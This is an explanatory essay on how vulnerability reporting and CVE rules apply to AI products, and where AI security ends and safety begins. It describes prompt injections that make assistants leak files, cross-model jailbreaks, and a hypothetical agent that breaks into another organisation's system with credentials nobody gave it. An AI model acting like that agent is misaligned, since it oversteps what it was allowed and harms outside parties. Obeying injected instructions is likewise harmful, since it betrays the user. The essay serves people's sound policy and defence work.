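# Where AI security ends and AI safety begins in vulnerability reporting

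## How software flaws are reported, and what changes when the product is an AI system

Vulnerability reporting is the practice of reporting security weaknesses in computer products to an organisation that can repair them. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality (by reading data), integrity (by altering it) or availability (by knocking out a service), or that lets someone violate a security policy. Over several decades, software companies, governments and independent researchers have developed a shared procedure for these reports, with public identifiers, databases, agreed periods of secrecy and sometimes cash rewards.

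Some reports about AI systems fit this procedure badly. For example, a chatbot may give forbidden advice when a user presents the request as a story, or a hiring model may score one group of applicants lower than another. Someone has to decide whether to treat each report as a security vulnerability, a safety problem or neither. That decision determines who must act, who is told, whether the finder is paid, and sometimes whether anyone works on the problem at all. The arguments over these categories are hard to follow without knowing the ordinary procedure, because most of the categories began as extensions of it or complaints about it.

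### One bug, from finder to scanner

On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a bug in React, a widely used code library for building websites. The bug was in the part of React that runs on a website's server, where it unpacks requests from visitors' browsers into data and calls functions with that data. Without a password, an attacker could send a request that made the server run the attacker's own code during the unpacking. React's advisory (React, 2025) rated the bug 10.0, the maximum on CVSS, the usual severity scale.

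Davidson sent the report to Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within its published scope. A reporting channel's scope defines the products and kinds of problem it accepts. Many suppliers pay nothing for reports but can still publish a disclosure policy. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with four partner agencies, lists what a policy should include: how to send a report, which kinds of testing the supplier permits, and a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. The guide suggests acknowledging a report within two or three business days.

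Meta's security staff confirmed the React bug in one day, and a fix existed the next day. Hardly anyone outside knew about the bug yet. This private period, or embargo, is part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. During the embargo, the React team brought in hosting providers, the companies whose machines run other people's websites, and they put temporary mitigations in place. A mitigation makes a vulnerability less likely to cause harm, or less harmful, while a fix removes it. The team warned site owners to update at once rather than rely on the mitigations.

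Attackers may find the same bug independently during an embargo, and CISA warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. React's embargo lasted four days. On 3 December, the React team released corrected versions with the advisory but withheld the technical details until more sites had updated.

The advisory identified the bug as CVE-2025-55182. This identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort to identify and catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Each vulnerability gets an identifier, called a CVE ID, and a short public entry, called a CVE Record. The ID is meant to ensure that a supplier, a journalist and a government agency all mean the same vulnerability when they use it. That works best if each ID covers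 only one vulnerability, and in September 2026 the program's board began turning this recommendation into a requirement, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

The CVE program leaves much of the numbering to other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which it authorises to assign IDs within an agreed scope. For many CNAs, that scope is their own products. CISA encourages suppliers to apply, arguing that they are best placed to describe their own vulnerabilities. The arrangement also gives suppliers considerable say over whether an embarrassing report becomes a public record. Kapko (2026), in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*, raised the question of trust when Flock, a maker of surveillance cameras and licence plate readers, became a CNA for its own equipment in October 2026.

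Some suppliers are not CNAs, and some do not respond to reports. For these cases MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that provides the program's secretariat, runs a CNA of last resort. It prefers that the supplier request the ID, but it accepts a valid request from the finder if the supplier refuses or does not reply. An ID does not guarantee a fix, and a finder who needs help pressing a supplier for one can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and suppliers. The Infosec Institute's *How to reserve a CVE* recommends CERT/CC to finders whose supplier is moving too slowly or resisting a patch.

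After publication the record passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. NIST's analysts "enrich" records by adding details such as a severity score, a machine-readable list of affected products, and a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of weakness types. The change log in NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) shows that NIST added the affected versions and the type CWE-502, "deserialization of untrusted data", on 5 December. On the same day CISA added the bug to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit and gave federal agencies until 26 December to act. Four days later CISA brought the deadline forward to 12 December.

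Most organisations that run React learn of such bugs from a scanner rather than from researchers or advisories. A scanner is a program that compares the software on their machines with a list of known vulnerable versions. Rapid7 (2025), a scanner maker, added the React bug on 4 December, a day before NIST's analysis, and told customers to upgrade to version 19.0.1, 19.1.2, 19.2.1 or later. It took five days for the bug to go from a researcher's discovery to a customer's scan results. The process worked because Meta's staff could reproduce the bug, one team was responsible for the code, and that team could name a version that fixed it.

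The chain is under strain even for ordinary software. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer enrich every record, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched a record number of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 and still fell behind. NIST now gives priority to critical software and software that the US federal government uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). It also continues to prioritize bugs on CISA's list of those that attackers already exploit. Other records stay in the database with no date for analysis, so a report about an AI product can receive a CVE ID and still reach customers without the added details.

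When an AI tool finds a bug in ordinary software, such as a web browser or a printer driver, the flaw is in that software rather than in the AI system. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on such tools in July 2026, where some participants described tenfold increases in incoming reports. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which also concerns these tools, is a six-month trial in which leading AI companies may assign IDs to bugs they find in the products of suppliers that are not CNAs, if no other CNA has done so within 72 hours.

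### The layers of an AI product

A report about an AI product may concern any of its several layers. The weights are a file of numbers, often billions of them, produced by training. They determine how the model turns input into output. No programmer wrote them, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Ordinary software loads the weights into memory and serves the model's answers to users. The application built around this software, such as a chat window, an email assistant or a tool for sorting job applications, controls what text reaches the model and which files, accounts and tools the model can operate.

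Guardrails are training or filtering that a developer uses to try to stop a model from producing content or taking actions the developer forbids. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a description by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that covers both changes to the model, such as training it to refuse, and external tools, such as separate classifiers. These guardrails may belong to different companies, since the developer trains the model and the deployer builds it into a product or service and runs it.

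The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" come up in nearly every dispute about these products. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its guardrails are meant to prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone places in material a model reads, so that the model acts for someone other than its user or operator.

The old procedure works well for the software that loads a model's weights. In January 2026, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) disclosed a bug in PyTorch, a standard library for building and running models. An attacker could craft a model file that corrupted memory when PyTorch opened it and could potentially run the attacker's code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the bug. GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database, lists the code-hosting company GitHub as the CNA and includes CWE-502 among the weakness types, which is also the type NIST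 chose for the React bug. In both cases, a program unpacked data from an untrusted source without checking it sufficiently. Each party's responsibilities were the same even though the data in the PyTorch case was a neural network.

### Where the procedure strains

Reports about a model's behaviour are harder to check because most services pick each word of an answer partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a jailbreak works 3 times in 100, a supplier's staff who try it ten times have about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, and might reasonably close the report. Repairs are hard to confirm for the same reason. If the company retrains the model and the jailbreak then fails a hundred times in a row, a success rate of 3% would still have produced that result about one time in twenty. Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, but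 an engineer can usually find the faulty lines and see why the bug comes and goes.

*Securing AI*, an early study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how disclosure would have to adapt to machine learning. It points out that defenders of traditional software can often confirm a vulnerability without exploiting it, for example by using a scanner to look up a version number. With a machine-learning system they may have to run the attack, especially if the supplier has tailored the model to each customer and the weakness exists in only one customer's copy. CSET also judged that attacks on such systems were brittle, failed often and had caused less disruption in the world than in the laboratory. That judgement is now dated, because criminals have since bypassed the guardrails of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public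 Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports.

Several suppliers' models may also share one weakness, much as the React bug reached at least six other frameworks and build tools. Those products depended on React's own packages or contained them, so a single upstream team could write the repair and the others could adopt it. Competing AI companies do not build their models from a common package, so there is no upstream team to notify. If one style of prompt works on four companies' models, the companies probably trained them in similar ways on similar text. The finder must contact each company separately, and the companies must then agree on an embargo. The first to publish exposes the rest, and CISA's warning about leaks fully applies. A coordinator such as CERT/CC handles cases with many parties, but it still needs to know which product is affected, and "language models in general"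 does not identify a specific product or version.

A developer often cannot repair a model by patching one spot, because no identifiable part of the weights contains the error. The alternatives are to retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or restrict what the application lets it do. CSET found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix the problem only partly, while adding expense or making the system perform worse, and concluded that more of the burden would fall on users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic, writing in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak.

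The two positions are compatible if the "fix" stops the technique in the report but not similar ones. Conventional patches can fall short in the same way. React (2025) disclosed two further bugs on 11 December and, on the same day, a third CVE ID for a case that the first repair had missed. The React team could search a bounded piece of code for missed cases, but for a jailbreak the missed cases are all the other ways of wording a request, and no one has a method for listing them. A company that runs its model on its own servers does have an advantage over React, because it can change the model for every customer at once without anyone installing anything.

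### Five test reports

Five imagined reports serve to test the competing categories.

1. A library runs hostile code when it opens a model file. A researcher shows that anyone who downloads a doctored file of weights and loads it gives the file's author control of the computer. The PyTorch bug is a close real counterpart.
2. An email makes an assistant leak its user's files. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, one message contains hidden instructions, and the assistant sends private documents to a stranger.
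3. One kind of prompt defeats several companies' guardrails. The finder has tried it on models from competing developers, and it gets forbidden answers from all of them, though not on every attempt.
4. A screening model marks down one group. An employer uses it to sort job applications, and it gives members of that group lower scores than equally qualified applicants. There is no attacker.
5. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions of its own, uses credentials that nobody gave it and enters another organisation's computer system. Its user had asked for something harmless, and no outsider had tampered with it.

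Davidson knew that React had a bug and where to report it. Whoever finds the hostile model file is in much the same position. But a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, and perhaps only the employer and the company that sold the model can see a pattern in the scores. When an agent goes beyond its task and enters another organisation's systems, that organisation may be the first to notice, but it has no contract with the developer and may not know which company's model was involved.

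Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no disclosure channel. Even a finder with a clear case may therefore have nowhere to report it. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks, so someone who finds a jailbreak or a biased model has to guess whether a channel built for bugs like React's will accept the report.

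## Four tests for telling security from safety

Whoever runs a company's security mailbox has to decide which reports belong there. Four common tests are whether there is an attacker, whether the problem harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether the victim is the system's owner or user or an outsider, and whether a specific fix exists. The hostile model file is a security matter by all four. For the other test reports, the results differ to varying degrees, partly because "safety" had a narrower meaning before AI researchers adopted the word.

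### Safety and security before AI

Engineers traditionally use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are sets of conditions that could lead to an accident. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of aviation, where safety covers aircraft facilities and operating procedures, while security covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. The two jobs need different experts, and an organisation can do one well while neglecting the other. The US Food and Drug Administration already had rules for managing risk in medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity.

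When US officials considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, they often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because information about security could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. Software bugs are embargoed out of the same worry about helping an attacker. The officials also had to specify whether they meant safety or security, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both.

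In AI, "safety" came to cover much more. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the term to concerns from the mid-2000s that future systems might outstrip human control. Those concerns were about danger from the system itself, with or without an attacker. Some later writers also included deliberate misuse, as the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* did explicitly. Qi and colleagues found that some security specialists treat safety as a part of security. Developers have tended to prefer the word "safety". In one Meta report on its Llama models, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security".

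### The four tests

Lin and colleagues want to return to the engineers' usage, and their test is whether there is an attacker. They define AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation to see whether the numbers match. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the message, because she can compute a new checksum too. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Bob gets a wrong message in either case, but the defence that works depends on whether someone changed it deliberately.

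The attacker test is easy to apply to the hostile file, the email that makes an assistant leak files, and the biased screening model. It is harder to apply to a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues put jailbreaking under security because they have a malicious user in mind, but many people try to trick chatbots out of curiosity or for amusement, and Qi and colleagues concede that these users fall into a grey area. The prompt and the forbidden answer may be the same whoever types the prompt. A company that receives the report cannot know who will use the technique next, so its staff will probably ask whether someone *could* use it maliciously. That looser test would count far more reports as security problems. Even the screening model could potentially qualify, since Lin and colleagues observe that adversaries might exploit a model's predictable biases.

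HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, uses the second test. Its guide *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, which shares its title with the paper by Lin and colleagues, defines safety testing as trying to stop a model from producing harmful content, such as bomb instructions or offensive language. It defines security testing as trying to stop bad actors from using the AI to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the systems around it.

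HackerOne's security example closely resembles the email test report. Google had given its Bard assistant access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. In less than 24 hours, three hackers showed that hidden instructions could make Bard send out a victim's emails, and Google paid them $20,000. The safety example is an exercise for Snap, which offered bounties to hackers who could get its image generator to produce prohibited pictures in eight categories it had chosen, including violence, self-harm and eating disorders. The hackers were deliberately attacking Snap's filters, so the exercise looks like security work under the attacker test. HackerOne classes it as safety because the result is a harmful picture rather than a leak or a broken system.

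But "integrity" leaves room for argument. Qi and colleagues count a jailbreak as an integrity failure because the attacker stops a guardrail from doing its job. This is their answer to critics who say that jailbreaks hardly matter because a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are usually naive and impractical. On the integrity view, the guardrail has failed however poor the instructions are, and studying guardrails now prepares developers for models whose answers will be more dangerous. That is a good reason to do the research, but the definition is not much help in sorting reports. It would count every bypassed guardrail as a security vulnerability, even if the user only got the chatbot to write a rude limerick.

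The third test, also from Qi and colleagues, concerns the victim. They say that safety typically means preventing harm that a system might do to the world outside it, while security means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. The person whose assistant leaks files is the victim of an attack on their own system, while the rejected job applicants are outside the system that scored them. In the jailbreak, the user got the forbidden answer they asked for, so any victim is likely to be a stranger. That makes it a safety problem, unless one takes seriously the same paper's integrity argument and regards the guardrail as the thing under attack.

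The victim test gives its strangest result when an agent enters another organisation's network using credentials nobody gave it. From the developer's side, this is a safety failure because the agent has harmed someone outside. But the organisation's staff will find that an intruder has used stolen or misplaced credentials, and they will be right to treat it as a security incident.

The fourth test comes from Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Transluce classes a problem as a security vulnerability only if a specific, feasible technical fix exists. The results of applying all four tests to the five reports are below.

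| Report | Attacker | Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability | Victim | Specific fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile model file | Yes | Yes, potentially all three | The person who opens it | Yes, a corrected library |
| Email that leaks files | Yes | Yes, confidentiality | The assistant's user | Partly: the application can block one way out, but the model may obey other hidden instructions |
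| Prompt that defeats several guardrails | Depends on the user's intent | No for HackerOne, yes for Qi and colleagues | Usually someone outside | Perhaps for this wording, but not for every variant |
| Biased screening model | No | No | Job applicants, who are outside | Sometimes |
| Agent that enters another system | No | Yes, in the other organisation's system | The other organisation | For the agent's access, yes; for its behaviour, uncertain |

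The screening model's entry in the last column may look odd, because the model could be easier to repair than the jailbreak even though it is a safety problem under the other three tests. If the bias comes through a single piece of information, such as an applicant's postcode, the employer may be able to remove that information and check the scores again. An evaluator can use the existence of a fix to judge whether warning the developer in advance is likely to do any good, which is a separate question from whether the problem concerns security.

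### How Transluce draws the line

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) combines several of these tests. It covers problems that Transluce's staff discover while evaluating AI systems. Transluce wants to warn developers early when doing so is likely to reduce harm, but also to remain free to publish and to hold developers to account.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that meets three conditions. It must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to exploit it in a way that gives them meaningful help and could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term. And it must have a feasible, specific technical fix. Ordinary cybersecurity bugs generally qualify. So does a "small minority" of guardrail weaknesses, either because they concern priorities such as cyberattacks and biological weapons or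 because they are broad enough to serve such purposes. The policy's example of a broad weakness is the universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's guardrails across many kinds of forbidden request.

Transluce calls most of the other problems it finds "behavioral flaws", though "flaw" usually covers vulnerabilities too. Its examples include flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech, harm to users' mental health and the sexual grooming of minors. The grooming example shows that the distinction between behavioral flaws and vulnerabilities is not based on severity.

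Transluce will generally report a security vulnerability to the developer before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will not normally wait more than 60 days after notifying the developer, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the weakness may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may tell those companies too.

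Behavioral flaws have no such timetable. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose them and whether to tell the developer before the public. Its staff consider whether a fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to act before the flaw is made public, and whether secrecy would protect the public. For example, publicizing that a chatbot encourages users' delusions may help people choose a safer product and be of little use to an attacker.

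The policy has five exceptions. Transluce may withhold dangerous details, especially for models with public weights, which nobody can recall and patch. It may hold back some test prompts to check later whether a repair works, and it may redact personal information. It may skip the warning for developers that retaliate against researchers or do not promise them legal protection. If it has signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for special access, that agreement may override the policy.

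The email attack would probably qualify as a security vulnerability, because it threatens confidentiality and the developer can at least close the route the files leave by. The screening model would count as a behavioral flaw. The agent would too, even though it broke into somebody's system, because no malicious actor exploits it. The policy provides for notifying developers and platforms that host the model, but it has no rule for warning the organisation whose system the agent entered.

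Transluce includes universal jailbreaks because they are severe and broad, but they fit its definition awkwardly. The definition also requires a specific fix, and a developer that blocks one version of a jailbreak may leave many others working. A looser reading would count blocking the reported technique as enough. Ordinary security practice needs some looseness too, because the React bug was a vulnerability on the day Davidson reported it, before anyone had written the repair. But the looser reading would also let in many narrower jailbreaks, which Transluce then has to exclude on grounds of severity. A strict reading is worse, because a developer could argue that no fix is feasible and so move a dangerous jailbreak out of the class that has a 60-day limit.

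Barton-Cooper and Gleave want cybersecurity's disclosure norms to apply to jailbreaks, and they cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If those reports are right, the broadest jailbreaks easily meet Transluce's condition about malicious actors. The disagreement is over the condition about a fix.

Transluce wrote the policy partly to satisfy AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which also organised the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter's more than 100 signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, ask AI companies to limit non-disclosure agreements and to allow only temporary redactions, for reasons such as privacy, security and public safety.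 Those terms would narrow the exception that lets a private agreement override Transluce's policy. The letter lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which all evaluate AI risks, as early adopters of AEF-1.

Transluce's policy leaves it to case-by-case judgment whether a developer deserves advance warning of a behavioral flaw, so the evaluators' independence matters. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 does too little to protect that independence. Its employment check covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman's examples include a coauthor of a Transluce report on mental health who had earlier consulted for OpenAI, whose model the report evaluated. This does not show that the evaluation was biased, but an evaluator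 who hopes for a job or further access has a reason to decide that a developer deserves advance warning.

### Technical difference or turf

The disagreements might reflect a technical distinction that people do not yet apply consistently. Qi and colleagues describe one. Accidents happen at a fairly stable rate, which engineers can estimate and try to reduce, but an attacker looks for the weakest point and exploits it repeatedly. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million. A service that handles ten million requests a day will have about ten accidental failures a day, but an attacker who knows which request triggers the failure may be able to cause it every time.

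The mathematical objective differs accordingly. Loss measures how badly a model behaves on a given input. In safety work, developers usually choose the model's settings to minimise its average loss over a large, fixed collection of inputs. In security work, they try to minimise its maximum loss over all the inputs an attacker might choose. A guardrail that prevents most accidental harm is a useful safety measure, but security researchers may lose confidence in a defence after a single attack gets past it.

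This explains why the two fields have separate experts and methods. It does not determine whether the jailbreak belongs to security or safety, because both kinds of analysis apply to the same guardrail. Developers typically train a model to refuse a large collection of forbidden requests, which is the averaging method, and then users look for the worst case.

The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, offers another way to understand such disputes. He uses "boundary-work" to mean the way scientists describe science to set it apart from rival activities. They do this to win authority and money, to deny both to rivals, and to protect their independence. His main example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who had to defend science against both the church and practical engineers. Tyndall chose the description that suited his opponent,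 stressing that science was empirical and useful when he argued against the church, and stressing its theoretical side when he argued against the engineers. Both descriptions had some truth in them.

If Gieryn is right, an AI company will probably describe the same jailbreak differently in different settings. In a US court, it might prefer to blame an attacker. Qi and colleagues note that a company without guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes, whereas a user who defeats good guardrails may break the legal link between the company and the harm. In its bug bounty, the same company saves money if jailbreaks count as a safety matter and are out of scope. This need not be cynical, since Gieryn accepts that people also draw boundaries to cope with conflicting demands. A security team that wants to take jailbreaks seriously still has to keep the number of reports manageable.

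Some of the evidence fits Gieryn's account. In a reply that Cullen (2025) published for CERT/CC, the Chinese developer DeepSeek called one report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability". Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, a web page from 2025, invited people to improve "AI safety" by submitting universal jailbreaks, so one short form used both vocabularies. The line Transluce draws also protects its freedom to publish, as Gieryn would predict of any profession. This evidence doesn't prove a motive, because a disinterested reader of HackerOne's definitions might well have given the same answer as DeepSeek, and Transluce states its interest openly.

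In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) focus more on what happens after the categories are chosen. According to the Social Science Research Council, their cases include the international classification of diseases, racial classification under apartheid and a catalogue of nurses' work. They write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another" (quoted by Peter Morville). They consider this inescapable, but they also call it an ethical choice and therefore dangerous. They add that such systems are "ordinarily invisible" to the people who live with them.

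Their work suggests examining the reporting forms. A form that requires a product, a version number and a way to exploit the problem does not fit a report from an applicant who suspects that a model marked them down. The employee who closes that report may have no stake in the outcome and may not feel they have made a decision. The statistics then omit the failure, and the next person to consult them concludes that such failures are rare.

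These explanations suggest different remedies. Lin and colleagues hope that precise definitions will reduce the confusion, which they should do if the dispute is mostly technical. If Gieryn is closer to the truth, companies and researchers will argue over the new definitions with the same interests as before. The technical explanation fits the hostile model file, on which everybody agrees, but it fits jailbreaks less well, because specialists who fully understand the technology still classify them in opposite ways.

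### The safety institutes change their names

In 2025, the British and US governments changed where they draw the line between AI security and AI safety. In February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's stated tasks include working with industry on voluntary standards and evaluating AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The Commerce Department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities.

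No technical discovery prompted either change, which weakens the view that the line simply follows the technology. The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said, however, that it had focused on security from the start, so the new name may have described its existing work better than the old one. The government's use of "security" fits the attacker test but not the victim test, because most victims of fraud or a biological weapon have no connection to the AI system that a criminal misused. The biased screening model is outside the British institute's stated focus, no matter how many applicants it affects.

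The international body that links these institutes now uses neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), and its members say they have refocused on the science behind evaluations. In July 2026 the British institute, AISI, announced that the network had completed its first best-practice guidance, which is meant to support third-party evaluators.

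## What the CVE Program counts as a vulnerability

More than 530 organisations, known as CNAs, can assign CVE IDs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). They all work from the CVE Program's Operational Rules, version 4.2.0 of which took effect on 25 August 2026. Each rule is an obligation (MUST), a recommendation (SHOULD) or a matter of discretion (MAY). Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can both comply and still disagree about the same report.

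### A definition in two halves

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first covers weaknesses that can be exploited to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

The policy half is much broader than the harm half because it doesn't require any particular kind of damage. The policy can be implicit. People who use an email assistant reasonably assume that it won't send their files to strangers, and that assumption would probably count as one. The word "behaviors" also suits language models, whose faults can't be traced to a line of code.

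The word "security" limits what counts, but the program's glossary doesn't define "security policy". Suppose a developer forbids using its chatbot to plan a poisoning. A CNA could call that rule a security policy because it is meant to stop criminals, or a content policy because no computer system is at risk. HackerOne would presumably give a different answer from Qi and colleagues.

It is also unclear whether a report must satisfy both halves or only one. Clause 4.1.2 does not settle this. Under this clause, CNAs are not to accept a report unless the problem has a security impact, such as more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, or "another violation of security policy". The last example repeats the phrase that needs explaining.

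### Who decides first

The definition is loose, so a lot depends on who applies it. Version 4.0 of the rules, from May 2024, introduced the "right of refusal", which the program's podcast, We Speak CVE, called a new fundamental concept. This gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign an ID, and that CNA is often the product's supplier.

If the vulnerability is already public and the supplier refuses to assign an ID or stays silent for 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it finds one, direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign the ID.

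A finder who has kept the report private is in a weaker position, and has to open a dispute if the supplier concludes that there is no vulnerability. Under version 4.2.0, the finder can go to a CNA of last resort without a dispute if the supplier accepts that the vulnerability exists but chooses not to assign it a CVE ID. These rules give an impatient finder a reason to publish, which is unfortunate for a jailbreak because publication makes the technique available to everyone before the companies have responded.

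Under clause 4.1.1, other CNAs should agree when a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability. No matching clause covers a supplier's decision that its product has none, but that decision still has a strong effect in practice because somebody has to spend time contesting it.

Since the 2026 revision, a CNA must offer finders a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning or publishing it, or give up its right of first refusal. An AI company that accepted reports only through a bounty programme that bans publication would probably break this rule.

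In January 2026, the program's governing board discussed a real dispute, with the names removed. A supplier had received a report and did not at first consider the problem a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE, which put the two CNAs in contact, and the second CNA eventually published the record. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the 72-hour period for assigning an ID is meant to start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. That seems to conflict with the current text for public vulnerabilities, under which the 72 hours start when the Root learns of the refusal. On the board's reading, the deadline does not limit how long the parties can argue over whether a vulnerability exists, and with AI products that argument is likely to take most of the time.

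A party that loses a dispute can still have its objection noted, because a CNA can mark a published record as "disputed" and must then add an explanation. According to the CVE Program's minutes, board members debated in October 2025 what to do about records that remain disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final determination, while others preferred to show both views and let the record's users decide. The second approach seems more realistic for jailbreaks. A panel can establish what a prompt does, but the parties usually agree on that already and disagree about what "security" means.

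Sometimes no CNA wants a case. The chair of the program's researcher working group called this the "Spider-Man" effect, after the picture of identical Spider-Men pointing at one another. The group has been testing a "dibs" process, in which a CNA with a broad scope claims an orphaned vulnerability. According to the CVE Program, the group had coordinated more than ten cases this way by November 2025. This kind of confusion could easily arise when one company builds an assistant on another company's model.

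The CNAs of last resort are also under pressure. According to the CVE Program's notes on its July 2026 forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said they may have to make decisions with incomplete technical information while overloaded suppliers struggle to validate findings. A doubtful AI report that the supplier has rejected may therefore reach people with little time to assess it.

### The rules that matter most for AI

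Clause 4.2.3 prohibits a CNA from using the type of technology as the "sole basis" for deciding whether to assign an ID, and it gives artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. The rules mention AI nowhere else. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report only because it involves a neural network, but the clause allows it to reject the report for other reasons. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), which cover a discussion of the new rules, record that a CNA "still has discretion about what to assign for".

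If a CNA accepts that a vulnerability exists, it should assign an ID if the vulnerability is public or soon will be (clause 4.2.2). It should also disclose the vulnerability if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their own risk. A vulnerability in a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers often doesn't meet the last condition, because the developer can quickly fix it for every customer. Unless the potential harm is significant, the developer can then leave the vulnerability undisclosed and still follow the recommendation.

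Some companies assign CVE IDs in such cases anyway. In June 2024, Microsoft began issuing CVE records for cloud vulnerabilities that require no action from customers, and Google followed, according to the CVE Program's December 2024 minutes. The rules now include a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. A CNA can identify the affected product by date as well as by version number, which helps when the product is updated frequently.

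CNAs should assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix is available, which differs from Transluce's policy. In its pilot for AI companies that find bugs in other people's software, the CVE Program asks for a record of any public vulnerability that meets the criteria, "regardless of severity level".

Clause 4.1.6 is the biggest obstacle to counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Under it, a CNA should not treat the ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation as a vulnerability. The usual example is antivirus software. Virus scanners are expected to miss some viruses, so it would be pointless to issue an ID for each new virus that gets past one. The clause makes exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in how a supplier has implemented the technique.

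Until August 2026, the CVE Program's example of this exception was a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails to do so. If a company advertised a filter for questions about nerve agents, a researcher could judge the filter against that claim, but this rewarded companies that promised nothing. The new wording concerns the technique itself, so a finder now has to show that the filter hardly works or that its code contains a bug. Both versions include "for example", so a CNA could still consider a broken promise, but it has less encouragement to do so.

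Clause 4.1.13 helps finders by allowing CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities, or new types of vulnerability, when society or technology changes. The program's examples are encryption methods that faster computers have made insecure, and changing attitudes to sending data unencrypted. Jailbreaks could come to be recognised in the same way. A bypass that once produced a useless recipe for a toxin deserves another look when the model becomes competent at chemistry. But the clause uses the word MAY, so a CNA can keep to the old view without breaking the rules.

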